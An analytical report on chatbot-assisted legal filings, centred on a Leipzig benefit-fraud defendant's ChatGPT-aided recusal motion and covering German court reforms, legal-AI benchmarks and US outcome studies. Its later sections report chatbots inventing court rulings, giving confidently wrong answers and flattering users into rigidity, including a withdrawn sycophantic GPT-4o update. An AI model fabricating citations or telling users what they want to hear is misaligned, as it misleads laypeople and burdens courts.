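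Fees have advanced furthest politically. A government bill before the Bundestag, the federal parliament, contains rules for "querulous" suits, brought by people who sue endlessly and without reason. Social courts can already charge someone who persists with a plainly abusive case. According to Roloff, the bill would let them demand an advance on that charge, usually €30, and the case would be treated as closed if the claimant hadn't paid after three months. The labour judges' association, BRA (2026), wants the same rule for the labour courts. The newspaper taz reported on 20 November that the state justice ministers were calling for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee".

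VdK (2026), a large welfare association, welcomes the reform's general aims and calls the state of the social courts worrying. But the €30 advance is about 5% of the monthly standard benefit for a single adult, so it could stop a poor claimant whose case a judge wrongly considers abusive. The bill also seems aimed at the wrong people, since someone who believes a chatbot's bad advice is mistaken rather than querulous. And a judge still has to read a filing before deciding that it is abusive. A general fee on urgent applications would deter more of the weak ones, but it would also burden people who apply because they have no money, which is why German social courts don't charge them now.

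Roloff also wants a discussion of compulsory representation in the labour courts, which would put a trained person between the chatbot and the judge. Social law has too few lawyers for this. The members of parliament who questioned the government cited 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in labour law. Lawyers receive €42 for subsidised advice, or €102 if they also deal with the authority, according to figures from the welfare adviser Harald Thomé that Sell reproduces. If representation were compulsory in minor criminal cases, the state would have to appoint a lawyer for everyone who couldn't afford one, and initially pay the fees.

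Lawyers wouldn't necessarily write less, either. The same ministers complain in the Justizministerkonferenz's *Sachgerechte Rechtsanwaltsvergütung in zivilgerichtlichen Massenverfahren* (2026) that specialised firms are burdening the civil courts with standardised, automated and partly AI-assisted documents.

A duty to disclose AI use would take little effort to follow and would finally produce some figures on that use. But courts couldn't check the answers, and many people would not know about the rule. Judges might also read a labelled filing with less patience. That would be unfair to someone who used a chatbot only to correct his German, the use NRV's judges recommend.

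Help at the start of a case would probably do more good than any of these restrictions. NRV proposes simple digital access to the social courts with help for users, and Roloff suggests online forms. A form for a recusal motion could be limited to the facts that the law requires, which fit on one page. But people can ignore the form and attach the chatbot's 40 pages anyway, and the states may not want to pay for human assistance.

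BRA welcomes a smaller planned change to the civil procedure code, under which a recusal motion would no longer necessarily force a court to cancel an imminent hearing. This would reduce the delay caused by weak motions, while a judge could still be removed if the motion were justified. Criminal courts can already continue a trial for a limited time while a recusal motion is pending.

### Are more people asserting real rights?

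Welfare-rights groups say the same jump in urgent cases shows how great the need is, according to *Eilverfahren gegen Jobcenter-Bescheide sprunghaft gestiegen* (Danielmeier, 2026). Their best argument is how often job centres turn out to be wrong. According to Sell, about a third of the suits that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction of the decision, as did between a quarter and a third of the objections. In 51% of the successful objections, the authority's own mistakes or omissions were decisive.

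If so many decisions are wrong, some people who never used to challenge them must have been losing money they were owed. A chatbot that gets them to object is useful, even if the letter is too long. But these success rates are from 2025, before the large jump in cases in 2026. They show that job centres often make mistakes, but not whether the additional cases were good ones.

In Saxony, Leipzig's state, claimants fully or partly won 21.22% of the suits that the three social courts decided in 2025, down from 23.35% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state government's press service. The rate was 26.34% in 2022, so it may have been falling for reasons other than AI. It covers only the 3,563 suits that ended with a judgment or similar ruling. Claimants withdrew another 5,643, and authorities conceded some cases before a ruling, which helps to explain why the national figure for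 job-centre suits is higher.

A falling success rate would not by itself prove the judges right. Suppose the courts used to receive 100 urgent applications, of which 30 succeeded, and now receive 225. The table below shows what different success rates would mean.

| Success rate now | Successful applications | Extra successes | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 68 | about 38 | about 87 |
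| 20% | 45 | 15 | 110 |
| 13.3% | 30 | 0 | 125 |

In the last row, AI has only added to the courts' work. In the middle row, the success rate has fallen by a third, but 15 more people have got help they were entitled to, while 110 more applications have failed. Whether the extra help justifies the extra work depends on how long each failed application takes and how badly the 15 needed the money. If the rate has held at 30%, a fee would be the wrong answer, because the courts would mainly need more judges and the job centres would need to make fewer mistakes.

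The courts could test the judges' complaint with fairly little effort, because they already record how urgent cases end. They could publish the results for each year, separately for people with and without lawyers. A collapse only among those without lawyers would support the complaint. A panel could then read a random sample of those people's filings, including the short, competent ones that nobody now suspects a chatbot wrote.

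## Did the AI-written motion decide the outcome?

The headlines about Hinz combine three claims: ChatGPT wrote the motion, the motion got the judge removed, and the judge's removal ended the case. There is good evidence that ChatGPT did much of the writing. The motion probably got the judge removed, though not because of the chatbot's legal arguments. The last claim is the weakest, because a case this small could well have ended the same way under the first judge.

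### What came from ChatGPT and what came from Hinz

The fuller accounts agree that ChatGPT helped with the motion, but none gives it sole credit. UNN says Hinz drafted the text himself with the chatbot, and Life.ru adds that it helped him work out a clear legal position. These accounts presumably come from Hinz, but The Podium Media reports that the motion cited non-existent court rulings, which supports his claim that he used ChatGPT. Language models often invent rulings, while a layman working from books would be unlikely to.

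ChatGPT had no contact with the judge, so any true statement in the motion about the judge's conduct must have come from something Hinz typed in or uploaded. A recusal motion depends mainly on such facts, and the specific errors that The Podium Media reports are all in the legal part.

Hinz may still have learned from the chatbot that an accused person can challenge a judge, which a defence lawyer would know but a security guard might not. In that sense, he may be right when he says he could never have done it without AI, even if every legal argument in the motion was worthless.

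### How a motion full of mistakes can succeed

A recusal motion succeeds if just one of its allegations would make a reasonable person fear bias, even if the rest are baseless. Hinz's complaints about due process may have only expressed disagreement with a ruling, but a single letter or remark in which the judge treated his guilt as settled could have been enough.

The invented rulings would not have weakened such a ground. Invented facts would have been far more dangerous, because the challenged judge could have denied them and pointed to the case file, but none of the press accounts mentions any invented facts.

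The decisive ground may even have arisen after Hinz filed the motion. German courts accept that a challenged judge's official statement can itself give reason to fear bias, for example if the judge ridicules the accused in it. A long motion with imaginary case law might well have provoked an irritable reply, and ChatGPT's text would then have helped Hinz by annoying the judge. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would fit The Podium Media's report that the court accepted the bias claim for reasons other than the strength of the AI's arguments.

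The judge may also have simply stepped aside, though this would not have reduced the judge's caseload. The Leipzig local court's plan for allocating criminal cases, Justiz Sachsen's *Richterliche Geschäftsverteilung* (2025), credits the case to the judge who takes it over and deducts it from the first judge's count, so the first judge should get a new case in its place. But exchanging a file with an 18-page bias motion for an ordinary one could still save some work.

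Recusal motions usually fail, even when lawyers write them. Amtsgericht Würzburg rejected both motions in the case against the member of the state parliament, and the regional court in Leipzig rejected several from Gil Ofarim's lawyers. These examples don't establish a success rate. But if success is rare, a badly argued motion that succeeds probably does so because the incident behind it was hard to explain away or because the judge chose not to contest it.

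In either case, one page describing the incident would probably have worked just as well. So if ChatGPT gave Hinz the idea of challenging the judge, that idea mattered more than the pages it helped him write.

### Why a new judge could drop the case without agreeing with him

A discontinuance under section 153 depends on minor guilt and a lack of public interest in prosecution, not on how the first judge behaved, so the new judge did not need to read the motion. When Korabelov.info reports that the court agreed with Hinz's arguments, it is describing the decision about the judge, though its wording suggests a decision about the fraud.

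The allocation plan suggests that the new judge had no part in deciding the motion either. Under the version of 1 April 2025, cases of fraud against the Federal Employment Agency go to a specialised group, in which three judges were taking new ones. If an accused person challenges one of these judges, that judge's second deputy rules on the motion, and if it succeeds, the first deputy takes over the case. The deputies are the other two judges.

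So unless someone was absent or the court had changed the plan by October, one colleague ruled on any contested motion and the other took over the case. Life.ru's report that another judge reviewed the documents and closed the case probably refers to the second colleague. The documents would then have been the case file, including the agency's evidence, rather than mainly the motion.

The change of judge could still have helped Hinz in ways unrelated to his arguments. The new judge may have been more willing to drop small cases. The case had also grown older, which German courts treat as a reason for leniency. In a benefit-fraud appeal in Bavaria, LG Ingolstadt (2022) counted both the age of the offences and the length of the proceedings in the defendant's favour. The new judge also had to prepare the case from the beginning, and a prosecutor could reasonably have doubted that seven days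 of benefit justified the effort.

The timing gives this explanation some support. The case was still open seven months after the March hearing date, and it ended at most about seven months after the October decision. But it may have ended then only because someone had looked at the file again. It is also uncertain how long the first judge had the case, because the court moved some unscheduled benefit-fraud cases from one judge to another on 1 April 2025.

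### How often charges end without a conviction

Most people whose cases reach this stage are convicted. In Baden-Württemberg, a large state in the south-west, the criminal courts dealt with 113,161 people in 2023 and convicted 96,404 of them, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg. The other 16,757, or 14.8%, received a different decision, such as a discontinuance or an acquittal.

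Discontinuances, like the one Hinz got, are much more common than acquittals. In the state of Hesse, the Hessisches Statistisches Landesamt counted 6,575 people with discontinued cases in 2013, 11.4% of the total, and 1,023 acquittals, or 1.8%. By 2024 the acquittal rate had fallen to 1.3%. A discontinuance is therefore usually the first option to consider for an accused person who hopes to avoid a conviction.

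These rates understate how often someone who contests a charge avoids a conviction. Hessisches Statistisches Landesamt's *Wegen Verbrechen und Vergehen rechtskräftig Abgeurteilte in Hessen 2002 bis 2023* (2024) explains that the total includes everyone who received a penal order. Many of those people never object and are therefore convicted. If people who didn't object made up half of the total in Baden-Württemberg, almost 30% of everyone else would have avoided a conviction.

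The totals also cover every kind of crime and all criminal courts, not just the local ones. Traffic offences pull the average down, since only 9.8% of people in these cases in Baden-Württemberg avoided a conviction in 2024. The figures don't separate a €242 overpayment from a large fraud, or first offenders from people with a long record.

They also leave out cases that prosecutors drop before a trial court opens the main proceedings. If the Leipzig prosecutors withdrew the charge and then closed the case themselves, statistics of this kind would probably not include Hinz's result.

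### Three other benefit cases

Individual examples give a better idea of what matters in benefit fraud cases. Milk reports that one of the two defendants in Kamen had received about €900 from the employment agency while working. He said he had assumed the authorities exchanged the data automatically. The judge was sceptical, because the file showed several contacts with the agency in which he could have mentioned his new jobs. Even so, the case was to end once he paid €1,200 to a heart charity, and he was repaying the €900 in instalments.

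The other Kamen defendant had worked for a logistics company while his household received almost €2,500 from the job centre. He said he had put his employment contract in the job centre's letterbox, but it was not in the file, and an employee testified that the office was extremely unlikely to have lost it. After a data check exposed the overpayment, he promptly sent in documents and began repaying the money. The judge acquitted him, saying it was possible, and not even unlikely, that he had meant to cheat, but that the doubt had to count in his favour.

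The man in the Bavarian case did much worse than either of them, though the sum was smaller. He had worked for about three and a half weeks in 2019 without telling the agency and received €690.25 too much. He confessed, had a defence lawyer and had repaid €60. But he had seven earlier convictions, some for similar offences, and was on probation from two prison sentences. LG Ingolstadt gave him three months in prison for the fraud and refused to suspend it. The Bavarian Supreme Court ruled on the case that December.

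| Case | Sum | Previous convictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinz, Leipzig | €242.34 | None reported | Dropped, with no payment reported |
| Employment agency case, Kamen | About €900 | Not reported | To be dropped after a €1,200 payment |
| Job centre case, Kamen | Almost €2,500 | Not reported | Acquittal |
| Ingolstadt | €690.25 | Seven | Three months in prison for the fraud |

The size of the overpayment does not explain the results, since the largest ended in an acquittal and a much smaller one in prison. The Ingolstadt man received a prison sentence mainly because of his record. German law allows prison terms of under six months only in exceptional cases, and the court made an exception because he had previous convictions and had repeatedly offended on probation. A first offender who owed €242.34 had little reason to fear such a sentence.

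The acquittal in Kamen suggests that Hinz might even have won at trial. If he contacted the agency as soon as he noticed the money, he behaved better than the Kamen defendant, who reacted only after a data check. A record of that contact in the agency's file would also have been stronger evidence than the Kamen defendant's unsupported story about a letterbox.

The recusal may have affected the terms on which the case was discontinued more than whether it was discontinued. The first Kamen defendant had to pay a third more than the sum he had wrongly received. At the same ratio, Hinz would have paid about €323 to a charity. A prosecutor who would have insisted on such a payment in March 2025 may not have thought it worth the trouble after the recusal.

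These cases can't show how likely each result was. Two trials that end without a conviction on the same day are newsworthy locally, and a prison sentence on appeal is more likely to appear in a legal database than a routine fine. The sample therefore leaves out what is probably the most common result, a fine by penal order that the accused pays without objecting.

### A rough estimate

Without the recusal, Hinz had perhaps a one-third to two-thirds chance of avoiding a conviction, though this is a guess. The tiny loss, the lack of any reported record and his claim to have contacted the agency suggest a better chance than the 30% in the example above. But the prosecutors charged him when they could have dropped the case, and the file may contain something the press hasn't reported, such as a warning letter or an earlier overpayment.

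Suppose his chance of avoiding a conviction was one-half with the first judge and three-quarters with the new one. Out of 100 people in his position, 50 would have avoided a conviction anyway and another 25 only because of the change. So a third of the 75 people who avoided a conviction would owe it to the recusal. If the chance with the first judge was one-third, that share rises to more than half, and if it was two-thirds, the share falls to about one in nine. This assumes that changing the judge never made anyone's result worse.

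ChatGPT can't have contributed more to the outcome than the recusal did, unless it also helped Hinz in some other way. It contributed as much if Hinz would never have challenged the judge without it, and almost nothing if he would have gone to the court registry and complained about the same incident in his own words. On these numbers, the motion more likely than not made no difference to whether he was convicted, but it could easily have made one.

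### Which documents would settle the question

A written decision on the recusal motion would show which allegation succeeded and whether it came from the motion. If the judge did not contest the motion, there may be no written decision, and the judge's official statement would be the best evidence. It would show whether the judge admitted an incident, disputed it or strengthened the case for recusal by the reply itself.

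The closing order should give the date, the legal basis and any condition Hinz had to meet, but it may not explain much more, since courts often discontinue minor cases in a sentence or two. The letters and call notes between the court and the prosecutors would be more useful because they should show who first suggested dropping the case and when. If a prosecutor had offered to drop it on the same terms while the first judge was still in charge, the recusal did not end the case. If the prosecutors had refused such a proposal before October and accepted it from the new judge soon afterwards, Hinz would have a much stronger claim that his motion decided the outcome.

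## How good is chatbot legal help in a layperson's hands?

One success in Leipzig can't show how well a chatbot would help the next person accused of a small fraud. The best models of late 2026 do well on German law exams. But American court records show no sign that people without lawyers win more often now that chatbots can write their filings, and there seems to be no study of the effect on criminal defendants.

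Hinz used ChatGPT in 2025. It ran mainly on GPT-4o until August of that year and on GPT-5 afterwards, and press accounts don't name the version he used. Both are several generations behind the models of December 2026, so the errors in his motion are a poor guide to what the same request would produce today.

### Why language models invent judgments

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from those it calculates are likely to follow the text so far. Unless the chatbot also runs a search, nothing in this process checks whether a court issued a ruling it cites.

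This method works badly for court citations because they contain arbitrary numbers in a regular format. The Federal Labour Court's decision on fabricated citations, for example, has the file number 2 AZN 339/26. The 2 stands for the court's second senate, AZN for the type of application, 339 for a running number and 26 for the year. A model trained on thousands of file numbers can imitate this format perfectly, but it can connect this number with this dispute only if its training text did so, preferably many times. Otherwise, the model is just as likely to produce 338 or 412 as 339.

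Lawyers usually follow a legal claim with a citation, so a model that imitates a lawyer's motion does the same, even if it hasn't learned a suitable ruling. Developers can encourage this habit when they train models to score well on tests, because a guess is sometimes right, while admitting ignorance normally gets no points.

German courts publish only about 1% of their decisions, according to *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a study of AI and online hate speech. This gives a model less German case law to learn from and makes the rulings it cites harder to check. A real local court ruling may be missing from every free database, so a layperson who can't find a ruling can't tell whether the chatbot made it up.

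### What search and legal databases change

A chatbot with access to the web or a legal database can retrieve documents and use their text in its answer. It can copy a file number from a document instead of generating one, and give the user a link. ChatGPT could already search the web in 2025, but the press accounts don't mention whether Hinz used this function.

Searching for sources makes AI tools less likely to invent things, but they still do it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading AI legal research tools. That figure includes answers that cite a real source for something it doesn't support. They tested the tools in 2024, so current versions may well do better.

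The errors also still reach courtrooms. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in a High Court case. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes the Guardian, which understood that the precedent came from an AI answer during an internet search. The prosecutor may have mistaken generated text for a search result, and a layperson could easily do the same.

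It is easier to check that a ruling exists than to judge whether it helps the user's case. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes free tools from the American non-profit Free Law Project that compare AI-written work with court records. She also warns of arguments that subtly hurt the client. Checking that a ruling exists won't reveal that it undermines the user's case, and a person without legal training may not notice the problem until the other side points it out.

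### Accuracy tests in 2025 and 2026

*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test for German law. It covers 32 models and 81 practice cases from a University of Passau course for the state examination in public law. The models had to write a complete legal opinion on each case without looking anything up. The instructions described each opinion as four hours' work. Three AI models graded every opinion against the course's solution, and the middle grade counted. The course's solution scored 100 when submitted as an answer, and an expert solution to the wrong case scored 0.

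In a separate task, each model had to recite 100 provisions that German courts cite often. The researchers measured how closely the wording matched the official text. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Exam essays (0–100) | Reciting provisions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.8 | 17.4 |
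| GPT-4o-mini | 19.5 | 16.3 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash came third, 23 points behind second place. The last two models in the table are smaller versions of those behind ChatGPT in 2025. The full versions were not in the test, but results from LEXam, a set of questions from Swiss law exams, suggest how GPT-4o might have done. GPT-5-mini scored 60.3 on LEXam and the full GPT-4o scored 56.9, according to *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*. If the two were similarly close on German public law, GPT-4o, which Hinz may have used for much of 2025, would have scored less than half as much as Claude Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the test.

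GPT-5-mini probably scored much lower on the German test because of the task as well as the law. LEXam asks separate questions with reference answers of about 250 words, whereas the Passau solutions are about 7,000 words long and the student has to work out which issues matter. The Passau task is closer to what an accused person needs from a chatbot, because nobody has told him which questions his case raises.

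The most common fault in the essays was leaving out relevant law. The solution cited 52 provisions. On average, a model cited about 14.5, and only about eight of those were among the 52. In one respect, an omission is worse for a layperson than an invented ruling, because it gives him nothing to look up. A chatbot makes this kind of mistake if it drafts a good motion against a judge but never mentions section 153.

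Giving the models the law raised their scores only a little. Zubaer and colleagues attached a search system for federal and Bavarian statutes to seven of the models. The best search method found almost three times as many of the relevant provisions as the worst, but no model gained more than 4.1 points with any method. When the researchers supplied nearly all the provisions in the solution, scores still rose by only two to six points. The weaker models evidently had trouble applying the law as well as remembering it. A model that runs its own searches and reads court decisions and commentaries might gain more, but the experiment didn't test that.

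Training a model specifically for law doesn't guarantee good answers either. *SteuerLLM* (2026) presents a model for German tax law that did better than general models of similar size on 115 tax exam questions, but the model came 25th out of 32 on the Passau cases. A product sold as a legal chatbot may therefore do well in one field of law and poorly in another.

One weakness of the Passau test is that AI models graded the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared GPT-4o's marks with a human committee's on a Polish legal exam and found that the AI's were uniformly higher. The Passau graders also disagreed on how highly to score the best model, Claude Opus 5, giving it averages between 70 and 90. They agreed much more on which models were strong and which were weak, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

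None of the Passau cases involves criminal law. *BenGER* (2026) includes criminal law among its 596 German exam-style cases and checks its AI grader against human markers on part of the material. But Zubaer and colleagues cite another study in which AI graders agreed with examiners far less on criminal law scripts than on public law ones. A convincing test for cases like Hinz's would need criminal lawyers to mark the answers.

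DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* cites an October 2025 report by the testing company Vals AI, in which ChatGPT scored 80% on a set of legal research questions and human lawyers scored 71%. The law firm adds that the remaining errors have become more dangerous because people stop checking a tool that is usually right. That is plausible, though a law firm has an interest in making this argument.

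How confident a wrong answer sounds matters to someone who can't judge its content. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 contract cases under Indian law and counted the answers that were wrong but highly confident. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave four, Perplexity nine and Meta AI 19. Meta AI often applied outdated rules, while rating its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. Meta AI, the weakest of the three, would have misled a user who judged answers by their tone.

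### The database of invented rulings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about material that AI invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives his total as 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Most involve self-represented people. According to UNC Law Library, they were involved in about 60% of the 1,058 American cases in early June. The share is higher in Canada, where Law360 Canada traced fictitious cases to self-represented people in 87 of 111 decisions up to March 2026.

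These counts don't show how often chatbots make mistakes, because nobody knows the total number of AI-written filings. The count of errors is also incomplete. Charlotin normally lists a case only if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or at least implied, that someone relied on invented material. The list therefore leaves out invented rulings that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but ignored without comment.

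A case like Hinz's would probably never appear on the list, because discontinued cases seldom produce a published judgment. Robert reports that Charlotin's coverage is strongest for the United States because American court information is easier to obtain. So a small German total would not be evidence that German chatbot users are more careful.

The 60% share may also reflect how much unchecked AI text self-represented people file, rather than a higher error rate. If they file 60% of all such text, they make no more errors per page than lawyers do. They may have no colleague to catch a mistake before the judge does. Lawyers who use professional tools get caught as well. In *United States v. Farris*, an American criminal appeal, Charlotin lists an invented scholarly work and two false quotations from a lawyer who had used Westlaw CoCounsel, a paid legal research product. The court removed the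 lawyer from the case without pay.

The number of new cases is falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. The true decline could be smaller, because he may later find more cases from recent months and judges may have tired of writing about a familiar problem. But the use of AI in court was still rising in early 2026. If AI-written filings increased while the number of invented rulings fell, the rate per filing must have fallen faster than the count.

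### From a good model to a good result

In an exam, the model receives a full set of facts and an examiner who knows the law reads its answer, whereas a self-represented person has to choose the facts and judge the answer himself. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) criticises tests of legal AI for assuming that a lawyer does both, even though developers often justify the technology as help for people who have no lawyer.

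An experiment in medicine suggests that laypeople may get much less from a chatbot than it can provide. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The obstacle was the conversation rather than the models' knowledge, as users often gave the chatbot incomplete information or failed to pick the right suggestion out of its answer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

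People who ask chatbots legal questions leave out facts too. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,252 users sent 3,847 legal questions to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. About 70% contained no facts about the user's case. This wasn't always a mistake, since about 65% asked for general information rather than advice, but it is one when the answer depends on a detail. For example, someone who asks whether keeping an overpayment is fraud, without saying when he noticed the money and when he told the agency, will get a correct account of section 263 but won't learn whether he committed fraud.

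The best evidence on trust comes from three experiments with 288 people, published by Eike Schneiders and colleagues in 2025. Participants read legal advice from lawyers and from a language model, and were more willing to act on the model's advice when they didn't know who had written it. In another of the experiments, people could tell the two apart better than chance, so the preference wasn't simply a failure to recognise AI writing. But the researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether they could find a legal error, and real defendants with something to lose might read more carefully.

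*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how Reddit users handle AI-generated legal advice in real disputes. A minority checked the advice by asking several models, and some posted it for other users to assess before acting. Others went ahead because the text looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them. People who discuss their legal problems on Reddit aren't typical, and if anything they should be more inclined to seek a second opinion than people who consult only a chatbot.

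Asking a second model is sensible, but it catches errors only if the two models make different mistakes. They may have learned the same outdated rule, and both will miss a fact the user left out of the question.

People can know that chatbots invent cases and still be unable to spot an invented one. In John and colleagues' survey of Indian students, 81.6% knew that invented cases can lead to punishment for contempt of court, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. A warning at the bottom of the chat window probably has the same limits, because the user learns that he should check the answer but gets no means of doing so.

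### When the chatbot takes the user's side

People usually consult a chatbot about a dispute after deciding who is to blame. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became surer they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

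These were personal quarrels, not lawsuits, but settling a case or accepting a discontinuance also requires a person to give up part of their grievance. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that users find wrong answers more credible when the answers fit a legal theory they already had. The insurer's account of Graciela Dela Torre, who dropped her lawyer after showing ChatGPT his email, describes this danger, though no court has tested that account yet.

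In April 2025, while Hinz's case was open, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Nobody has reported whether Hinz used that version. His motion alleged a series of violations, most of which a good lawyer would have cut. One would expect such a list from a chatbot that looks for support for the user's suspicion instead of checking which complaints would survive a reply, but an angry defendant working alone might have written the same one.

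Models can also improve, and companies keep changing how their chatbots respond to requests for legal help, as *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) notes. A finding about one version may therefore be out of date a few months later. According to the same study, it is unclear whether chatbots improve access to justice at all.

### What happened in American courts

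The largest outcome studies cover civil cases in the US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving self-represented people was about 11% until 2022 and reached 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, in the 2025 financial year. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants.

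To test whether chatbots caused the rise, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, some written by lawyers, through an AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The rise in cases was also concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. Patent cases, which need sustained expertise, showed little change.

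The results of the cases barely changed. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before chatbots spread and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, outright defeats fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because there were so many more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900. If those settlements brought people money they were owed, many more people benefited.

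The chances didn't get worse, although easier drafting might be expected to attract people with weaker cases. Either the newcomers' cases were about as good as the old ones, or AI help made up for their weakness. Shah and Levy can't separate these explanations, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time and court records don't show who used one. Their 180-day limit also leaves out slower cases, where the plaintiff may have had more to argue about.

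Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, tried to compare users with non-users directly. He collected 12,842 federal complaints by self-represented people and scored each for features typical of AI writing: even sentence lengths, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. He used complaints filed before ChatGPT's release to set a threshold score. The table compares later complaints that scored above and below it, excluding those on standard court forms.

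| Result | AI-style complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% of 406 | 53.6% of 1,911 |
| Ended at an early stage, before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% of 47 | 8.4% of 333 |

The AI-style complaints contained more legal citations per page but did worse. The difference in win rates could easily be due to chance, since there were only three wins in one group and 28 in the other. The difference in dismissals is less likely to be due to chance.

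Cohen-Sasson's findings don't show that chatbots hurt people's cases. The method detects text that looks AI-written, so it will mostly miss careful users who rewrite the draft in their own words. German judges who complain about AI-written filings notice the bad ones for the same reason. People in the AI-style group were also more likely to be filing for the first time (79% against 70%), and inexperience could explain some of the dismissals.

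Timing may also account for part of the gap. The share of AI-style complaints rose steadily from 2023 to 2025, so these cases are newer on average. Cohen-Sasson could count only cases that had ended, and a recent case that has already ended is more likely to be one a judge threw out quickly. Shah and Levy avoided this distortion by tracking every case for the same 180 days. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the problem, and comparing complaints filed in the same month would reduce it.

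According to a March 2026 report by the legal data company Lex Machina, people without lawyers filed more than 16% of federal employment lawsuits in 2025, up from under 10% in 2021. They lost on the merits more than 40 times for every win (*AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds*, 2026). That ratio leaves out settlements, which are how most successful employment claims end. It also doesn't separate chatbot users from others who represented themselves, and people without lawyers did badly in federal court long before ChatGPT.

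### Trials of AI help, and the one nobody has run

A randomised trial can deal with these problems. Researchers choose at random who gets the help, so the groups are otherwise similar on average, including in the strength of their cases. Several such trials have tested AI on legal work, but mostly with professionals or law students.

The trial closest to Hinz's situation was about public benefits. The American company Nava built a chatbot that answers questions about benefit rules using sources its staff had checked. In Nava's trial, 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions, and seeing the chatbot's responses raised their accuracy by 40% on average, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. The gains were largest on the hardest questions. Unlike a caseworker, though, a claimant often wouldn't know which facts matter or notice an odd answer. In a 14-week pilot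 in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use the tool less over time.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking debt cases in which the debtor never replied, and found that people who used it worked faster and more accurately. In an earlier trial that the study summarises, 59 law students did drafting tasks, and GPT-4 saved them a lot of time but hardly changed the quality of their work. In 2024 Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim of the University of California, Berkeley, ran a trial with legal aid professionals. All the participants had AI, and a randomly chosen group also got extra support in using it, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid*. The group with support did significantly better, which suggests that laypeople might also need support as well as access.

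Help with paperwork can be much less effective than a lawyer, even when humans provide it. James Greiner and colleagues ran a trial with tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts. All of them could get help filling in court forms, and a random group was also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of that group kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. A chatbot that only drafts documents resembles the help with forms. One that answers questions for months, as ChatGPT did for Hinz, offers more, but it can't negotiate with a landlord or represent a tenant in court.

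None of this evidence concerns people defending themselves against a criminal charge. Shah and Levy and Cohen-Sasson studied civil cases, and the growth they found was among people who chose to sue. Criminal defendants don't choose to be in court, so chatbots can't lower the average quality of criminal defences by attracting people with hopeless cases, and the disappointing American results may not apply to them. But an accused person can damage his position by writing too much, a smaller danger for someone suing over a consumer debt.

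For criminal cases, there are only anecdotes. Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts* mentions a man in Quebec who used AI to appeal his conviction for assault and uttering threats. Charlotin's database includes an Ohio criminal case in which a self-represented man cited an invented ruling. Neither case shows how the man would have done without the chatbot.

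Stanford University may soon provide better evidence on civil courts. In August it announced a grant to test tools for people without lawyers, and its researchers were already running one randomised trial (Stanford University, 2026).

A randomized trial in Germany could recruit people who have just received a penal order or a summons from a local court and have no lawyer. One group would get a current chatbot, with short instructions on which papers and facts to give it, and another would get only the usual court leaflet. A third group could get an hour with a lawyer, which is the realistic alternative for many of them. The main result would be how many people in each group avoided a conviction. Researchers would also need to record missed deadlines, the size of any fine and the court time each case took, since a chatbot might improve one of these results and worsen another.

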